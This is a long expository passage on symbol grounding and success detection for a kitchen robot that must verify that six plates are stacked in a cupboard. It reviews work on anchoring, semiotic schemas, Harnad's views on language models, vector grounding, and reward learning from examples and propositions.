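A perfect plate detector wouldn't be enough to check φ, because φ requires six different plates. The robot also has to keep track of which plate is plate3, even after its own arm has hidden the plate for a few seconds. Coradeschi and Saffiotti (2000), in *Anchoring Symbols to Sensor Data*, call this anchoring, which means creating and maintaining the link between a symbol and the sensor data that come from the same physical object. They divide it into finding an object, tracking it, and reacquiring it. Anchoring is narrower than symbol grounding because it concerns particular objects over time, not the meaning of words in general.

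*Anchoring in a grounded layered architecture with integrated reasoning* (Shapiro and Ismail, 2003) describes links between symbols and sensor data in a robot called Cassie. Its architecture, GLAIR, has three levels. The top level reasons with logical terms for objects, properties and actions. The middle level contains perceptual features and practised routines, and the bottom level controls the sensors and motors.

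In one version, Cassie worked in a room 17 feet square with a few coloured objects. A blue cube stood for a man called Bill, and coloured balls stood for other robots. Cassie's vision system represented each colour and each shape by a whole number. The engineers linked the term for Bill to the pair (13, 21), where 13 meant blue and 21 meant cube. They linked "blue" to a pair with only the colour filled in, and "people" to a pair with only the shape filled in. When someone told Cassie to find Bill, the top level passed the term for Bill to a routine in the middle level. That routine looked up the pair and had the bottom level move the cameras until a blue cube came into view.

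If the middle level held partial descriptions for "tall", "bearded" and "man", Cassie could also combine them into a description of someone it had never seen. This implements the idea in Harnad's zebra example, although engineers chose the features and wrote the links. Terms for actions worked similarly. The term for "going" was linked to a procedure that drove the robot to whatever matched the description.

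A kitchen version could link "white plate" to a colour and a shape, but that would not be enough for φ. Recognising a stack depends on how the plates are positioned relative to each other, and Shapiro and Ismail hadn't yet worked on recognising things by context, such as a shop clerk by his position behind a cash register. Six identical plates would also cause the same difficulty as the three identical red robots in Cassie's room, which all fitted one description by colour and shape. The robot doesn't need to know which plate is which to satisfy φ, but it must not count one plate twice.

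### When a robot loses track of its objects

*Using Domain Knowledge to Correct Anchoring Errors in a Cognitive Architecture* (Mininger and Laird, 2019) lists five ways anchoring can go wrong. An anchor here is the robot's record of one object, containing both its symbol and its perceptual data. The plate examples in the table are illustrations.

| Error | What happens | Example with plates |
|---|---|---|
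| False anchor | The robot has a record of an object that isn't there | A reflection becomes the sixth plate |
| Missing anchor | A known object has no record | A plate disappears from the records when another covers it |
| Misidentified anchor | A known object gets a new record | plate3 passes behind the arm and comes out as plate7 |
| Merged anchor | One record covers several objects | A stack of white plates becomes one thick plate |
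| Fragmented anchor | One object has several records | A plate with a blue rim becomes a ring and a disc |

Some of these errors keep a robot from detecting that it has succeeded. Mininger and Laird describe a block that hides the one beneath it. If the agent loses its record of the lower block, it fails to detect that it has reached a goal that depends on that block. Stacking plates is prone to this error because each new plate makes the ones below harder to see.

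A missing anchor can also produce a false positive. Suppose the robot has no record of the plate behind the toaster, and its specification requires only that every plate be in the cupboard. If the robot checks "every" against its own records, it will report success with five plates put away. The second part of φ would catch this mistake because it requires six plates.

To correct such errors, Mininger and Laird gave their agent two sets of anchors, one for what it perceives and one for what it believes. The agent compares them and looks for an explanation when they differ. If an object disappears from perception while something is blocking the camera's view of it, the agent continues to believe the object is there. If a new object appears, the agent waits one second before accepting it, in case it is only noise.

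They tested this on a robot arm with six foam blocks. The agent had to find, for example, the lightest block, and could measure the simulated weight only by moving a block to a marked area. If it lost track of a block, it had to measure it again. They compared four versions of the agent in four set-ups, with four runs of each combination:

- The version that relied on perception alone failed in every set-up, even without any stacking, because the arm hid each block on the way and the block then reappeared somewhere else.
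- Telling the tracking software about the agent's own movements solved the set-up without stacks, but the agent still had great difficulty with the others.
- An agent that also assumed that hidden objects continue to exist completed the task in all four set-ups.
- The full version, which could also handle merged and fragmented anchors, needed only slightly more moves in the harder set-ups.

There were only four runs, and the tracking software was simple even for 2019, which Mininger and Laird acknowledge made errors more likely. Still, the first result is informative, since the agent failed even with well-separated blocks when it could not connect what it saw before a movement with what it saw afterwards. The full version performed worse with more than 10 to 15 objects, and it couldn't detect when the tracker had swapped the names of two objects. A swap wouldn't affect φ, but a robot that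 had washed plate3 and not plate4 might then put the dirty plate away.

### What the robot expects to happen

Deb Roy, who builds robots that respond to speech, sets two conditions in *Semiotic Schemas* (2005) for a robot's belief that a cup is on the table to be grounded. The cup must have caused the belief, for instance through light reaching a camera, and the belief must support predictions about what will happen to the cup if the robot acts. Roy objects that Harnad's 1990 proposal covers only the first condition. If perception produces only inner pictures and labels, something still has to interpret them, which leads to a regress. A prediction avoids the regress because the robot can check it against what its sensors register next.

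The criticism is partly fair, because Harnad's iconic and categorical representations don't themselves predict anything. But he does require a grounded system to pass a behavioural test by discriminating, identifying and describing everything its symbols refer to.

Roy stores these predictions in schemas, which are networks of linked beliefs, actions and expected results. His robot, Ripley, has an arm with cameras and touch sensors on its gripper. The schema for a cup at a certain location predicts that the robot will see a region of a certain shape if it looks there, feel contact if it reaches there, and get a stable grip if it closes the gripper. If a prediction fails, the robot has a reason to lower its confidence that the object is a cup. The schema for a photograph predicts that looking will succeed and touching will fail.

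A robot can also use schemas to work out how to resolve an ambiguity. A round shape seen from above might be a flat disc, a ball or a can. Each would look different from the side, so the robot should look from there. A kitchen robot could tell plates from bowls in the same way.

Goals use the same components as beliefs. For "Put the cup on the plate", the schema contains the locations of the cup and the plate, and marks a relation between the two locations as something to bring about. The robot can therefore recognise the finished arrangement with the same sensors and categories it used to recognise the original one.

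Roy admits that his framework has trouble with sentences like "there are no cups here". The robot builds a structure for each thing it believes exists, and an absence has no natural structure. He suggests that a robot could keep a separate list of such constraints and compare it with its model of the scene, but he doesn't develop the idea. He also cites psychological evidence that people make systematic mistakes with similar statements. This matters for the owner's request because "all the plates are in the cupboard" implies that there are no plates on the table, in the sink or behind the toaster.

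### Who supplies the features?

All these systems get help from people. Cassie's engineers decided that the number 21 meant a person, and Harnad's neural network needs feedback about names. In *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Taddeo and Floridi (2005) argue that such help disqualifies a solution. They reviewed eight proposed solutions, and all eight failed a condition they call "zero semantical commitment", which forbids a solution from presupposing any of the meaning it is supposed to explain. In a passage quoted in *The Difficulties in Symbol Grounding Problem and the Direction for Solving It*, they trace the failure of Harnad's model to the way it is supposed to find invariant features. If a trainer has to tell the network which objects are plates, the network's category of plates depends on the category the trainer already has.

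In 1990, Harnad answered a related objection, that the members of many categories have no features in common. He replied that people couldn't sort objects by sight as well as they do unless invariant features existed, and that nobody had yet looked for them properly. His reply gives a reason to think such features exist, but it doesn't explain how a system could find them without using categories that someone else had defined.

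Roy accepts the borrowing. He designed much of Ripley's structure by hand, and argues that this is compatible with grounding because grounding concerns how a robot forms, checks and maintains a particular belief. An engineer can decide in advance what a cup schema contains, as long as Ripley itself detects whether there is a cup on the table. Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, rejects the condition because he thinks no solution can meet it, including the one that Floridi and Taddeo later proposed themselves. He argues that the sensible problem is how to explain and reproduce what meaning enables an agent to do.

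Taddeo and Floridi's objection is strong against a theory of how meaning could arise where there was none before, but much weaker against a kitchen robot, because the owner wants the robot to use the household's existing categories. A robot that formed its own category of flat round objects without human feedback might apply it flawlessly and so put the saucepan lids away with the plates. The owner can correct that by naming a few examples, but can't stand next to the robot all evening and tell it what is in every image.

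## Must an agent experience what a specification means?

People who disagree about whether a robot needs experience may mean different things by the word. They may mean exposure to sensor data from kitchens that satisfy the specification and kitchens that violate it, practice at moving plates and observing the results, or feeling, such as the pleasure of seeing a tidy kitchen. Someone who has put plates away for years has had all three. A network trained on photographs has had exposure but no practice. A robot arm that has stacked ten thousand plates has had both, but few people would say that it has felt anything.

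### Exposure, practice and feeling

A robot could learn to distinguish a full cupboard from one with a plate missing through exposure to examples. A detector trained only on pictures of finished kitchens can get a perfect training score by always outputting "yes", so it also needs examples of failures, preferably near misses such as five plates in the cupboard and one in the sink.

A working detector depends on somebody's exposure, though not necessarily its own. This is true even of a programmed detector that has learned nothing from examples. Suppose an engineer puts a scale under the shelf and writes a rule that reports success at 2.4 kilograms, because each of the six plates weighs 400 grams. The engineer had to weigh a plate to write that rule and would have to test it in a real kitchen to discover that a heavy casserole dish also triggers it.

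Practice can help an agent learn distinctions that are hard to see, such as whether a plate rests on the one below or leans against the wall. A detector doesn't need its own practice, because it can learn from recordings of another robot's pushes. Chen's detector, for instance, evaluates videos of robots it doesn't control. An agent may still have to act to use a detector, for example by opening a closed cupboard.

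The owner's feelings explain why they want the plates put away, and why dried egg on the third plate would bother them but a slight rotation would not. Feelings therefore help explain which specification the owner would have written with unlimited patience. But a success detector doesn't need to feel anything, because if two detectors give the same output for every observation, the plates end up in the same place even if only one detector feels satisfied.

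### The argument for experience

Many people nevertheless have the intuition that a machine without feelings can't know what "the plates are stacked" means. One argument for it has four premises:

1. An agent can work towards a specification only if it understands the words in it.
2. Nobody can learn what all the words mean from definitions alone.
3. The only other way to learn is through one's own experience of the things that the words refer to.
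4. Experience involves feeling.

If all four are true, an agent without feelings can't work towards any specification.

The shelf with the scale is a problem for premise 1. If it is connected to a lamp that signals when the owner should stop, it helps get the plates put away, yet it understands nothing. A defender could reply that the scale only measures weight, as the casserole dish shows. That is reasonable, but it makes understanding depend on how many unusual cases an agent gets right, which we can test without knowing whether the agent feels anything.

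Premise 2 is the point of Harnad's Chinese dictionary, and it has good support. Casey Kennington, who wrote *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, often asks computer science students what "red" means. One usually answers that it is a colour, which only names its category. Others mention wavelengths, colour codes or cells in the eye, but children learn to pick out red things without knowing about any of these.

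Premise 3 is too strong. Suppose a factory trains one robot in a thousand kitchens and copies its network into a second robot with the same camera and arm. The second robot recognises plates from its first minute, although it has never encountered one before. The experience that the network needed came from a different robot.

Premise 4 shifts from exposure and practice to feeling. The arguments for the earlier premises don't show that exposure or practice requires feeling, so the conclusion needs a separate argument that a machine without feelings couldn't detect or stack plates.

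This leaves the weaker claim that data from real plates must enter the process somewhere. Alberts (2020), in *Not cheating on the Turing Test*, similarly distinguishes between a stronger and a weaker reading of grounding. Alberts argues that building the stronger kind into AI looks problematic in practice and theory, and sets out requirements for the weaker kind in robots.

### Harnad on language models

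Harnad takes feeling more seriously than most participants in this debate, but he keeps it separate from grounding. In a dialogue with OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) says that understanding a sentence includes both what a person can do and what it feels like to understand. Science may explain the ability, but the feeling belongs to what the philosopher David Chalmers called the hard problem of consciousness. Harnad admits that he has no idea why grounding would not be enough without the feeling. He thinks GPT-4 lacks both grounding and feeling.

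Harnad's test for the "doing" side is an extended Turing test, T3. In Turing's original test, which Harnad calls T2, a machine's words must be indistinguishable from a person's. T3 also requires the machine to deal, as a person would, with the things its words refer to. Harnad thinks Searle's objection works only against T2. Searle could carry out a conversation program by hand, but not a robot's seeing and gripping, which are not just computation.

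Harnad also limits the need for grounding to content words such as "cat", which refer to things. Function words such as "if" have only uses that formal rules can describe. He estimates that at least 95% of a language's words are content words. The function words would include "all", which his 1990 paper left unexplained. The division works less well for prepositions such as "in" and "on". Linguists usually class them as function words, but a robot can't use a rule of grammar to determine whether a plate is in the cupboard.

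Harnad still holds that a description can ground a new word only if the learner has already grounded the content words in it. To estimate how many words a learner must ground directly, he and his colleagues looked for the smallest set of words that breaks every circle of definitions in a dictionary.

Suppose a reader who knows the adjectives has a dictionary with three entries: a plate is a flat dish, a dish is a shallow plate, and a ramekin is a small dish. No other entry uses "ramekin", so we can remove it, leaving "plate" and "dish", which define each other. If the reader learns either of these by sight, they can learn the other two words from their definitions. In real dictionaries, about 10% of the words remain after we repeat this removal until every word left helps define another. The smallest set from which a reader could learn all the other words contains about 1,000. There are many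 such sets, just as either "plate" or "dish" would do here.

A language model trained only on text has grounded none of those 1,000 words, so Harnad concludes that it has no indirect grounding either. In his view, it can still give others the grounding it lacks, as a printed dictionary does. For example, if GPT-4 tells the owner that a ramekin is a small round dish for baking a single portion, the owner learns to recognise ramekins.

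By this standard, a robot that finds and stacks plates has directly grounded "plate", at least to some degree. Harnad would still not say that it understands the owner, because he reserves understanding for machines that match the full range of human abilities for a lifetime, which is much more than the owner needs.

### Can a model refer to plates it has never seen?

The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière disagree with Harnad about language models. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they note that these models compute with vectors (lists of numbers) rather than the symbols Harnad criticised in 1990. A new form of the problem arises because a vector that represents "plate" seems to be related only to other vectors.

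Mollo and Millière illustrate this with a thought experiment that Bender and Koller published in 2020. Two castaways on neighbouring islands exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers both people itself. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when someone asked how to build a coconut catapult. Mollo and Millière doubt this, because language models often give plausible answers to such questions. But they accept that the octopus's messages intuitively seem to have no meaning of their own.

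Part of the dispute comes from the word "grounding", for which they find five uses. The plate examples are illustrations.

| Use of "grounding" | What it connects "plate" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Actual plates |
| Sensorimotor | Stored views of plates and movements for gripping them |
| Relational | Other words, such as "dish" and "saucer" |
| Communicative | What speaker and listener have agreed to count as a plate |
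| Epistemic | Entries about plates in a database |

Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the problem. They object to stored views much as Roy does, because a view is itself a representation and something still has to connect it to plates.

One answer comes from philosophical theories of how mental states can be about things. In these theories, for an internal state to be about something, it must carry information about that thing through a causal connection, as smoke carries information about fire, and the system must use that information. The state must also have acquired the function of carrying it, through evolution or learning. This function makes error possible. Smoke from a stage machine isn't mistaken about fire, because smoke doesn't have the function of indicating fire. But some neurons in the visual cortex evolved to detect edges, so they misrepresent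 the scene if they fire when no edge is there.

A success detector fits this account well. Training shaped its internal states because they helped it match people's labels for stacked and unstacked plates, so if it reports success in front of a poster of a full cupboard, it is making an error and not just reacting to a poster. However, the training examples limit how precisely its function is defined. If every labelled plate was white, nothing in the training determines whether the function is to detect plates or white discs.

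The account is harder to apply to a text-only model, which has never received a signal from a plate. Mollo and Millière reply that text carries information about the world because people wrote it while dealing with the world. They argue that some language models meet both conditions, particularly those refined through human feedback, where people rate answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. If raters prefer true answers about kitchens, for example, training may favour internal states because they carry information about kitchens.

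To show that having a body isn't the deciding factor, Mollo and Millière imagine a brain implant that records everything a person perceives and does. Engineers collect lifetimes of recordings from millions of people and train a network on them to predict the next few seconds. The network would link "plate" to the look, weight and sound of plates in great detail. Yet it would have had no more direct contact with a plate than a language model has, because other people did the seeing and lifting. Mollo and Millière regard its much greater information about plates as a difference of degree.

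Harnad, in the undated post *Vector Grounding?*, agrees that the problem is about reference but rejects the solution in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. He thinks the required relation between a word and its referent is the capacity to recognise and manipulate the referent, and that no text-only model has this capacity. He responded mainly to the abstract and says he only skimmed the rest, so he doesn't address the paper's implant example or its argument that evolution and learning give internal states their functions. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, also agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind, but maintains that the problem remains unsolved. *The Vector Grounding Problem* does not claim that language models understand anything, but *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that their understanding is real and not a simulation.

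Harnad disagrees with Mollo and Millière about whether reference depends on what a system can do now or on how its internal states came about. The answer makes little difference to whether an agent can check on the plates. Even if "plate" in a text-only model refers to plates, the model has no information about whether the owner's six are in the cupboard unless somebody supplies it or connects a camera. The copied robot from the factory can check, whatever one concludes about the origin of its concepts.

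### What text alone preserves

How much a robot still has to learn from its camera depends partly on how much of the world's structure is already in text. Mollo and Millière summarise several experiments on this, mostly about space and colour.

Liétard and colleagues (2021) tested whether the vectors that various language models had formed for cities and countries contain spatial information. They tried to predict a place's GPS coordinates from its vector, and to predict from two countries' vectors whether the countries share a border. Every model did better than chance, and larger models did better than smaller ones.

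Patel and Pavlick (2022) built small grid worlds from text characters, where the position of one character stood for a word such as "left" or "northeast". They showed language models the correct words for a few cases, then tested them on new grids and on related words missing from the examples. The smaller models failed, but GPT-3, the largest, succeeded even in worlds rotated so that the usual directions no longer applied. Memorised phrases about left and right would give wrong answers in those worlds.

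The same researchers gave models some colour names with their RGB codes and asked for the codes of other colours. An RGB code gives the amounts of red, green and blue from 0 to 255, so red is 255, 0, 0. There are about 16.8 million possible codes, so a random guess would rarely come close, and GPT-3 again performed well. Its training data may have included some of the answers, since many web pages list colour names beside their codes. But Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared language models' vectors for colour words with a colour space based on human perception, and found a correspondence. Li, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2023) extended the comparison beyond colour and space, and found similar structure in 12 text-only models and 14 image models.

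Mollo and Millière give no accuracy figures for these studies, and "better than chance" can mean only slightly better. The models are also old. Larger ones would probably do better, but a blog post about *The Vector Grounding Problem* notes that language models have since become more multimodal. Many now learn from images as well as text, so their results can't show what a model can learn from text alone.

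The results are also limited in principle. Suppose a model has learned from text that left is the opposite of right and that a clock's hands move to the right as they pass twelve. If someone swapped "left" and "right" in every sentence, all the relations between the two words would stay the same. The model needs an example from outside the text to determine which side of the shelf is the left. Patel and Pavlick gave their models such examples, although their grids were made of text.

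Harnad is therefore right that words alone are not enough, but his figure of 1,000 directly grounded words may overstate how much grounding a model still needs. If a model already has the right structure, a few examples might fix the reference of many words at once. This is more plausible for colours and directions, which form orderly systems, than for the difference between a plate and a saucer.

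### Colour without sight

In the same post, Harnad answers an anonymous correspondent who compares language models to people blind from birth, who know a great deal about colour because sighted people talk about it. Perhaps a language model learns about the whole world in the same way.

Harnad accepts that blind people understand what others say about colour, but he rejects the comparison with a text-only model. He argues that blind people can do this because they have already grounded enough words through touch, hearing and movement. Even Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood, had direct experience to build on, and a text-only model has nothing comparable. Neither Harnad nor his correspondent cites measurements of what blind people know about colour, so the case illustrates how far language can extend direct experience but not how much direct experience is necessary.

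Detecting a property is different from feeling it. A blind owner can check φ by touch, counting six plates and feeling whether each rests on the one below. If the owner also wants the blue plate on top, touch won't help, but a handheld colour sensor that speaks its readings will. The owner can then verify the requirement without ever having seen blue. Both the owner and a robot need some signal that differs between blue plates and others.

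### Grounding through goals

*Machines of Meaning* (Nunes and Antunes, 2024) defines grounding in a way that allows for such cases. Under this definition, an agent grounds a symbol by updating its model of the world as it experiences contexts where the symbol is relevant, and its goals determine what counts as relevant. The paper's example is the word "hunger", which people ground partly through having a digestive system. A robot will never be hungry as a person is, but it can still ground the word if hunger matters to its goals, for instance because its job is to feed hungry people.

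They even say that first-hand experience is irrelevant to grounding linguistic expressions. That seems to contradict their own definition, which requires experience of contexts. The most natural reading is that the robot has to deal with situations in which people are hungry but doesn't have to be hungry itself. On this reading, the kitchen robot needs exposure to dirty plates, and perhaps practice in washing them, but it doesn't need to find them disgusting.

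Nunes and Antunes also quote Chalmers's principle that a simulation of something can be the real thing if being that thing depends only on functional organisation. Success detection meets this condition, since anything that gives the right verdicts on its observations is a success detector. Philosophers disagree about whether feeling also meets it.

How a robot groups objects depends on its goals as well as its sensor data. Two robots with identical cameras could divide the same crockery differently. One that stacks plates would group them by whether they fit on top of each other, while one that appraises antiques would group them by maker. If a robot's goals determine what is relevant to it, a robot with unusual goals may also learn unusual meanings. Nunes and Antunes therefore consider a shared form of embodiment crucial for communication, though they don't require it for grounding a word.

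### Must the robot resemble its owner?

Bennett and Maruyama (2021), in *Philosophical Specification of Empathetic Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that a robot can infer its owner's intent correctly only if the two have similar drives and comparable past experiences. The robot in their design interprets its owner's behaviour by working out which goal would have made it act the same way. Its symbols stand for states of its own sensors and motors, and it uses the same symbol when it performs an action and when it observes someone else perform it. Bennett and Maruyama compare this to mirror neurons, brain cells that are active both when a person grasps something and when they watch another person do so.

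*On the Computation of Meaning, Language Models and Incomprehensible Horrors* (Bennett, 2023) gives a formal version. In simplified notation, let C be the set of goals that would explain what a speaker did. Let n(g) be how strongly the listener would prefer goal g for itself, and let w(g) be how many ways of acting g permits. The listener keeps the goals in C with the highest n(g). If several remain, it chooses the least restrictive one, which has the highest w(g).

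Suppose the owner puts the blue plate in the empty cupboard and then looks at whoever is helping. Three goals would explain this. The preference scores are made up.

| Possible goal | Score for a human guest | Score for a robot rewarded for saving power |
|---|---|---|
| All six plates in one stack, in any order | 8 | 2 |
| All six plates in one stack, with the blue one at the bottom | 8 | 2 |
| Only the blue plate in the cupboard | 1 | 9 |

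The guest keeps the first two goals and chooses the one that allows any order, because it permits 720 orders instead of 120. The robot concludes that the owner wanted one plate in the cupboard and returns to its charger. Its detectors may have worked perfectly, but it misread the request because it filled in what the owner hadn't said with its own preferences.

Bennett's proposed remedy is to build machines with human-like feelings. This doesn't necessarily require consciousness, because he allows reward functions to stand in for feelings if one isn't concerned with how they feel from the inside. He thinks that language models lack such drives and therefore don't mean anything by what they write, however useful it is. He also warns that an engineer who gets the balance of feelings slightly wrong might create a machine that means what it says but that people can't understand. In an extreme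 case, they might not even realise that its behaviour had a purpose. For example, if a machine put a plate behind the toaster every morning, its owner would probably assume that the camera was faulty.

A weakness of this account is that the listener's own preferences serve only as an estimate of the speaker's. Bennett justifies the estimate by noting that members of a species tend to have similar feelings. A robot could instead learn the owner's preferences from human writing or from the owner's corrections, and use them in place of n(g). With accurate estimates, it would choose the same goal as the guest without sharing any of the guest's feelings. Bennett also does not say how to measure the similarity of two agents' feelings or how much similarity is enough.

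Similar bodies don't guarantee shared categories either. As Nunes and Antunes point out, people with standard vision can distinguish millions of colours, yet most English speakers get by with 11 colour words, and Tsimane, a language of the Bolivian Amazon, has only three that every speaker knows.

Similar feelings still help when something happens that nobody mentioned. A guest who finds mould on the bottom plate will probably stop and wash it, because they wouldn't want to eat from it either. A robot without that reaction needs a rule about mould, enough examples to predict how the owner would react, or a reason to ask. The less the robot resembles its owner, the more open points in the table about the plates the owner has to settle in advance.

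## How can an agent learn a specification's meaning from its own experience?

The owner can settle some open points by example instead of in words. They could tidy the kitchen, let the robot look around, and ask it to restore the kitchen to that condition after dinner. They could also show it many scenes and tell it which ones have the plates put away. A robot that can already move plates might also learn some of the concepts it needs from the results of its own actions.

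### Exploring the finished kitchen

In Batra and colleagues' exploration method, the robot has a limited time or number of interactions in the tidy kitchen. It stores whatever it needs to restore the kitchen after someone makes a mess.

During the visit, the robot can open the cupboard, which it can't do in a photograph. Batra and colleagues also suggest a video filmed from well-chosen positions, but then the person filming has to anticipate what the robot might miss.

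However, the robot can't tell from one visit which features of the kitchen matter. Suppose it records that the plates are stacked in the cupboard, the dishcloth is on its hook, the lamp is on, and the chairs are under the table. The owner might require any combination of one or more of these four features, which makes 15 possible requirements. The tidy kitchen satisfies all 15. The table shows how many remain after the robot visits one more kitchen.

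| Second kitchen | Requirements still possible |
|---|---|
| Untidy; all four features differ | 15 |
| Untidy; only the plates and the dishcloth differ | 12 |
| Untidy; only the plates differ | 8 |
| Tidy; only the plates are as before | 1 |

An untidy kitchen that differs from the first tidy one in every respect doesn't narrow down the requirement, because any of the 15 possible requirements would explain why the owner calls it untidy. If only the plates are out of place, the requirement must include the plates, though it might also include the lamp. The second tidy kitchen shows that the requirement covers only the plates, because the owner accepted it with the lamp off, the dishcloth on the floor and the chairs pulled out. These examples suggest that a designer who adds untidy kitchens, as Batra and colleagues propose, should choose them carefully and vary the tidy kitchens as well.

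This method needs very few labels, but someone has to prepare each kitchen by hand. The goal is also specific to one place. In a holiday flat with different plates and cupboards, "the way it was before" has no meaning unless the robot has learned concepts such as "in" that apply in other kitchens too.

### Learning one predicate at a time

To teach a predicate through examples, an engineer collects observations in which it is true and observations in which it is false, and trains a classifier on them. The classifier estimates the probability p that the predicate is true. A common training penalty is −ln p when the predicate is true and −ln(1 − p) when it is false. Training adjusts the classifier to lower the average penalty.

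Training on near misses improves a classifier more than training on random failures, partly because near misses incur a larger penalty. Suppose a half-trained classifier for the whole plates requirement gives p = 0.01 to a photograph of a garden. The penalty is about 0.01, so the photograph barely changes the network. The engineer then adds a picture of six plates stacked on the counter, and the classifier gives it 0.95 because it has learned to respond to stacks. The penalty is about 3.0, or 300 times as large. To reduce it, the network has to use information about the cupboard.

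| Scene | All six in the cupboard? | One stack of six? | Mistaken rule that it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked on the counter | No | Yes | Any stack counts |
| Spread across the shelf | Yes | No | Any six plates in the cupboard count |
| Five stacked in the cupboard, one in the sink | No | No | Any tall stack in the cupboard counts |
| A garden | No | No | Hardly any |

Training a separate classifier for each predicate makes better use of these scenes. The stack on the counter is a positive example of "on" and a negative example of "in". A program then combines the classifiers' outputs according to φ, the formula for the plates requirement. But labelling takes longer, because for six plates a person has to judge six "in" facts and 30 "on" facts per image instead of giving one yes or no for the whole requirement.

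Errors also add up, because 11 facts have to be true in a finished stack. If the classifiers get each fact right 98% of the time and their errors are independent, they get all 11 right only about 80% of the time (0.98¹¹). The robot would often keep working after it had finished. It would stop too early much less often. With one plate still on the table, at least one "in" fact and one "on" fact are false, and the classifiers would have to get both wrong. Under the same assumptions, that happens less than once in a thousand checks, but it would be more common if a single cause produced errors in several classifiers at once.

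### Demonstrations with a commentary

People often produce near misses without trying, because they explain related things one after another. Tung, Harley and colleagues (2018) used this in *Reward Learning from Narrated Demonstrations*. Their teachers wore head-mounted cameras and microphones and described what they were doing as they moved objects around. A teacher might put an orange to the left of a bowl and then move it into the bowl. Speech recognition software transcribed the commentary, and a program cut the video wherever the sentence changed.

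The detector first locates the orange and the bowl using object detectors trained on existing image collections. A second network takes the words for the relation and each object's position and size in the image, and returns a score. It was trained to score the last frames of a demonstration higher than the first. Both sets of frames show the same two objects, so the network could only succeed by using their arrangement.

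Tung and colleagues tested four relations ("in", "behind", "left" and "right") with 100 simulated images each. Half of the images showed the relation, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50. A detector trained only on still images averaged 0.51. Further training with randomly chosen negative examples gave 0.50, and training with the narrated near misses gave 0.92. The near misses came from only 14 demonstrations, in about ten minutes of video. The random negatives were still images, so some of the gain may come from using video.

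Tung and colleagues then used the detector as the reward for a simulated arm that had to put objects into containers. The detector was right on 95% of test images. The arm succeeded in 88% of attempts with familiar objects and 50% with new ones. When the simulator supplied the true reward instead, the arm succeeded in 96% of attempts with familiar objects and 78% with new ones. A detector's accuracy on test images may therefore overstate how well it works as a reward.

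The arm also received a yes-or-no reward too rarely to learn from it. Even with the true reward, training failed once an attempt involved more than two moves. To give the arm more guidance, a program placed 3D models of the two objects in many positions and kept the arrangement that the detector scored highest. The arm then earned reward for moving its object closer to its position in that arrangement. This method requires a simulator and a 3D model of each object, and few people have 3D models of their dishes.

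### Learning symbols first and tasks later

In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025), an agent learns this kind of guidance from recorded data. It learns the meaning of a few symbols once, then combines them to train itself on tasks that nobody has demonstrated.

The symbols are propositions, which are statements such as "the red box is lifted" that are true or false in each state. The training data consist of recorded runs, with the truth value of every proposition at every step. One network learns to predict these truth values. A second learns a progress signal for each proposition and for its negation. For a proposition x and a state s, the signal estimates

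V_x(s) = E[γ^K]

where K is the number of steps until x becomes true if the agent acts as well as possible, E is the average over chance, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. With γ = 0.97, a proposition that is ten steps away has a value of about 0.74, and one that is 50 steps away has about 0.22.

A person then writes the task as a reward machine, a diagram of numbered states and arrows that takes in the true propositions at each step and returns a reward. Formally, it is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, AP, δ_u, δ_r⟩. U is the set of machine states, u₀ is the starting state, F is the set of states that end the task, and AP is the set of propositions. δ_u determines the next machine state, and δ_r determines the reward, from the current machine state and the true propositions.

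The machine state is a memory, like a marker that records whether a stack has ever fallen. If the task is to visit a red triangle and then a green one, the machine state is used to reward the agent for visiting the green triangle only after it has visited the red one. The policy therefore receives the machine state as well as the state of the world.

During practice, the first network judges which propositions are true after every action, and the machine turns its answers into rewards. Nobody else scores the agent. These rewards can be as rare as in the container task, so the agent also estimates how well it is doing:

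V(s, u) ≈ max [V_c(s) × (r + γ v(u′))]

The maximum is over the arrows that leave machine state u. Each arrow has a condition c, a reward r and a destination u′, and v(u′) is a rough value for u′ that does not depend on the state of the world. For a condition with "and", the agent takes the lowest of its parts' progress values, and for "or" the highest. The agent receives a small extra reward whenever V rises and loses some whenever it falls. This gives the agent feedback at almost every step, which researchers call a dense reward.

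Five propositions allow 2³² (about 4.3 billion) logically different conditions, but the agent has to learn only ten progress signals, which it can combine to estimate its progress towards any of them.

### The gridworld and the robot arm

Li, Klassen and colleagues tested the method in two simulated settings. The first was an 8-by-8 grid with six coloured shapes and five propositions (three colours and two shapes). The training data were 5,000 runs of 100 random steps each. The second was a robot arm with two drawers and three boxes in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. It had 11 propositions, such as whether a drawer was open or a certain box was in it. The researchers steered the arm by hand through 350 runs and deliberately handled at most one box in each.

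They compared the method with three networks that learned from the same runs without combining symbols. The first imitated the recorded actions, given a description of the task in temporal logic, a notation with terms such as "eventually" and "always". The second predicted rewards directly, and the third imitated recorded runs that had earned some reward. Both of these were trained with advance knowledge of the test tasks. The table gives average scores from the final version of the paper, measured with the true propositions.

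| Task | Best recorded run | *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* | Best of the three other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: red, green, then blue triangle | 1 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Grid: the same sequence, repeated | 3 | 5.36 | 0.04 |
| Grid: all six objects, in order of colour | 1 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Grid: red, blue, then green object, avoiding triangles | 1 | 1.00 | −0.14 |
| Arm: hold up the red box as long as possible | 736 | 1,538 | 0 |
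| Arm: pick up the red, blue, then green box | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Arm: find the green box and lift it | 1 | 0.61 | 0 |

The most striking result is on the three-box task, since no recorded run came close to completing it. The agent had learned about each box from different runs, and the reward machine supplied the order. Without the dense reward, the agent scored zero on all three arm tasks, because random movements almost never open a drawer or lift a box.

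However, perception was easy in both settings. The arm's observations were 78 numbers that gave the positions of the objects and the gripper, and the grid's "images" stated the colour and shape in each square. A kitchen robot would first have to find the plates in its camera images. Even 350 runs provided many labels, because every step of every run had 11 truth values. The grid data contained 2.5 million truth values in all. A hand-written program supplied the labels in both settings, but in a real kitchen people or another model would have to supply them.

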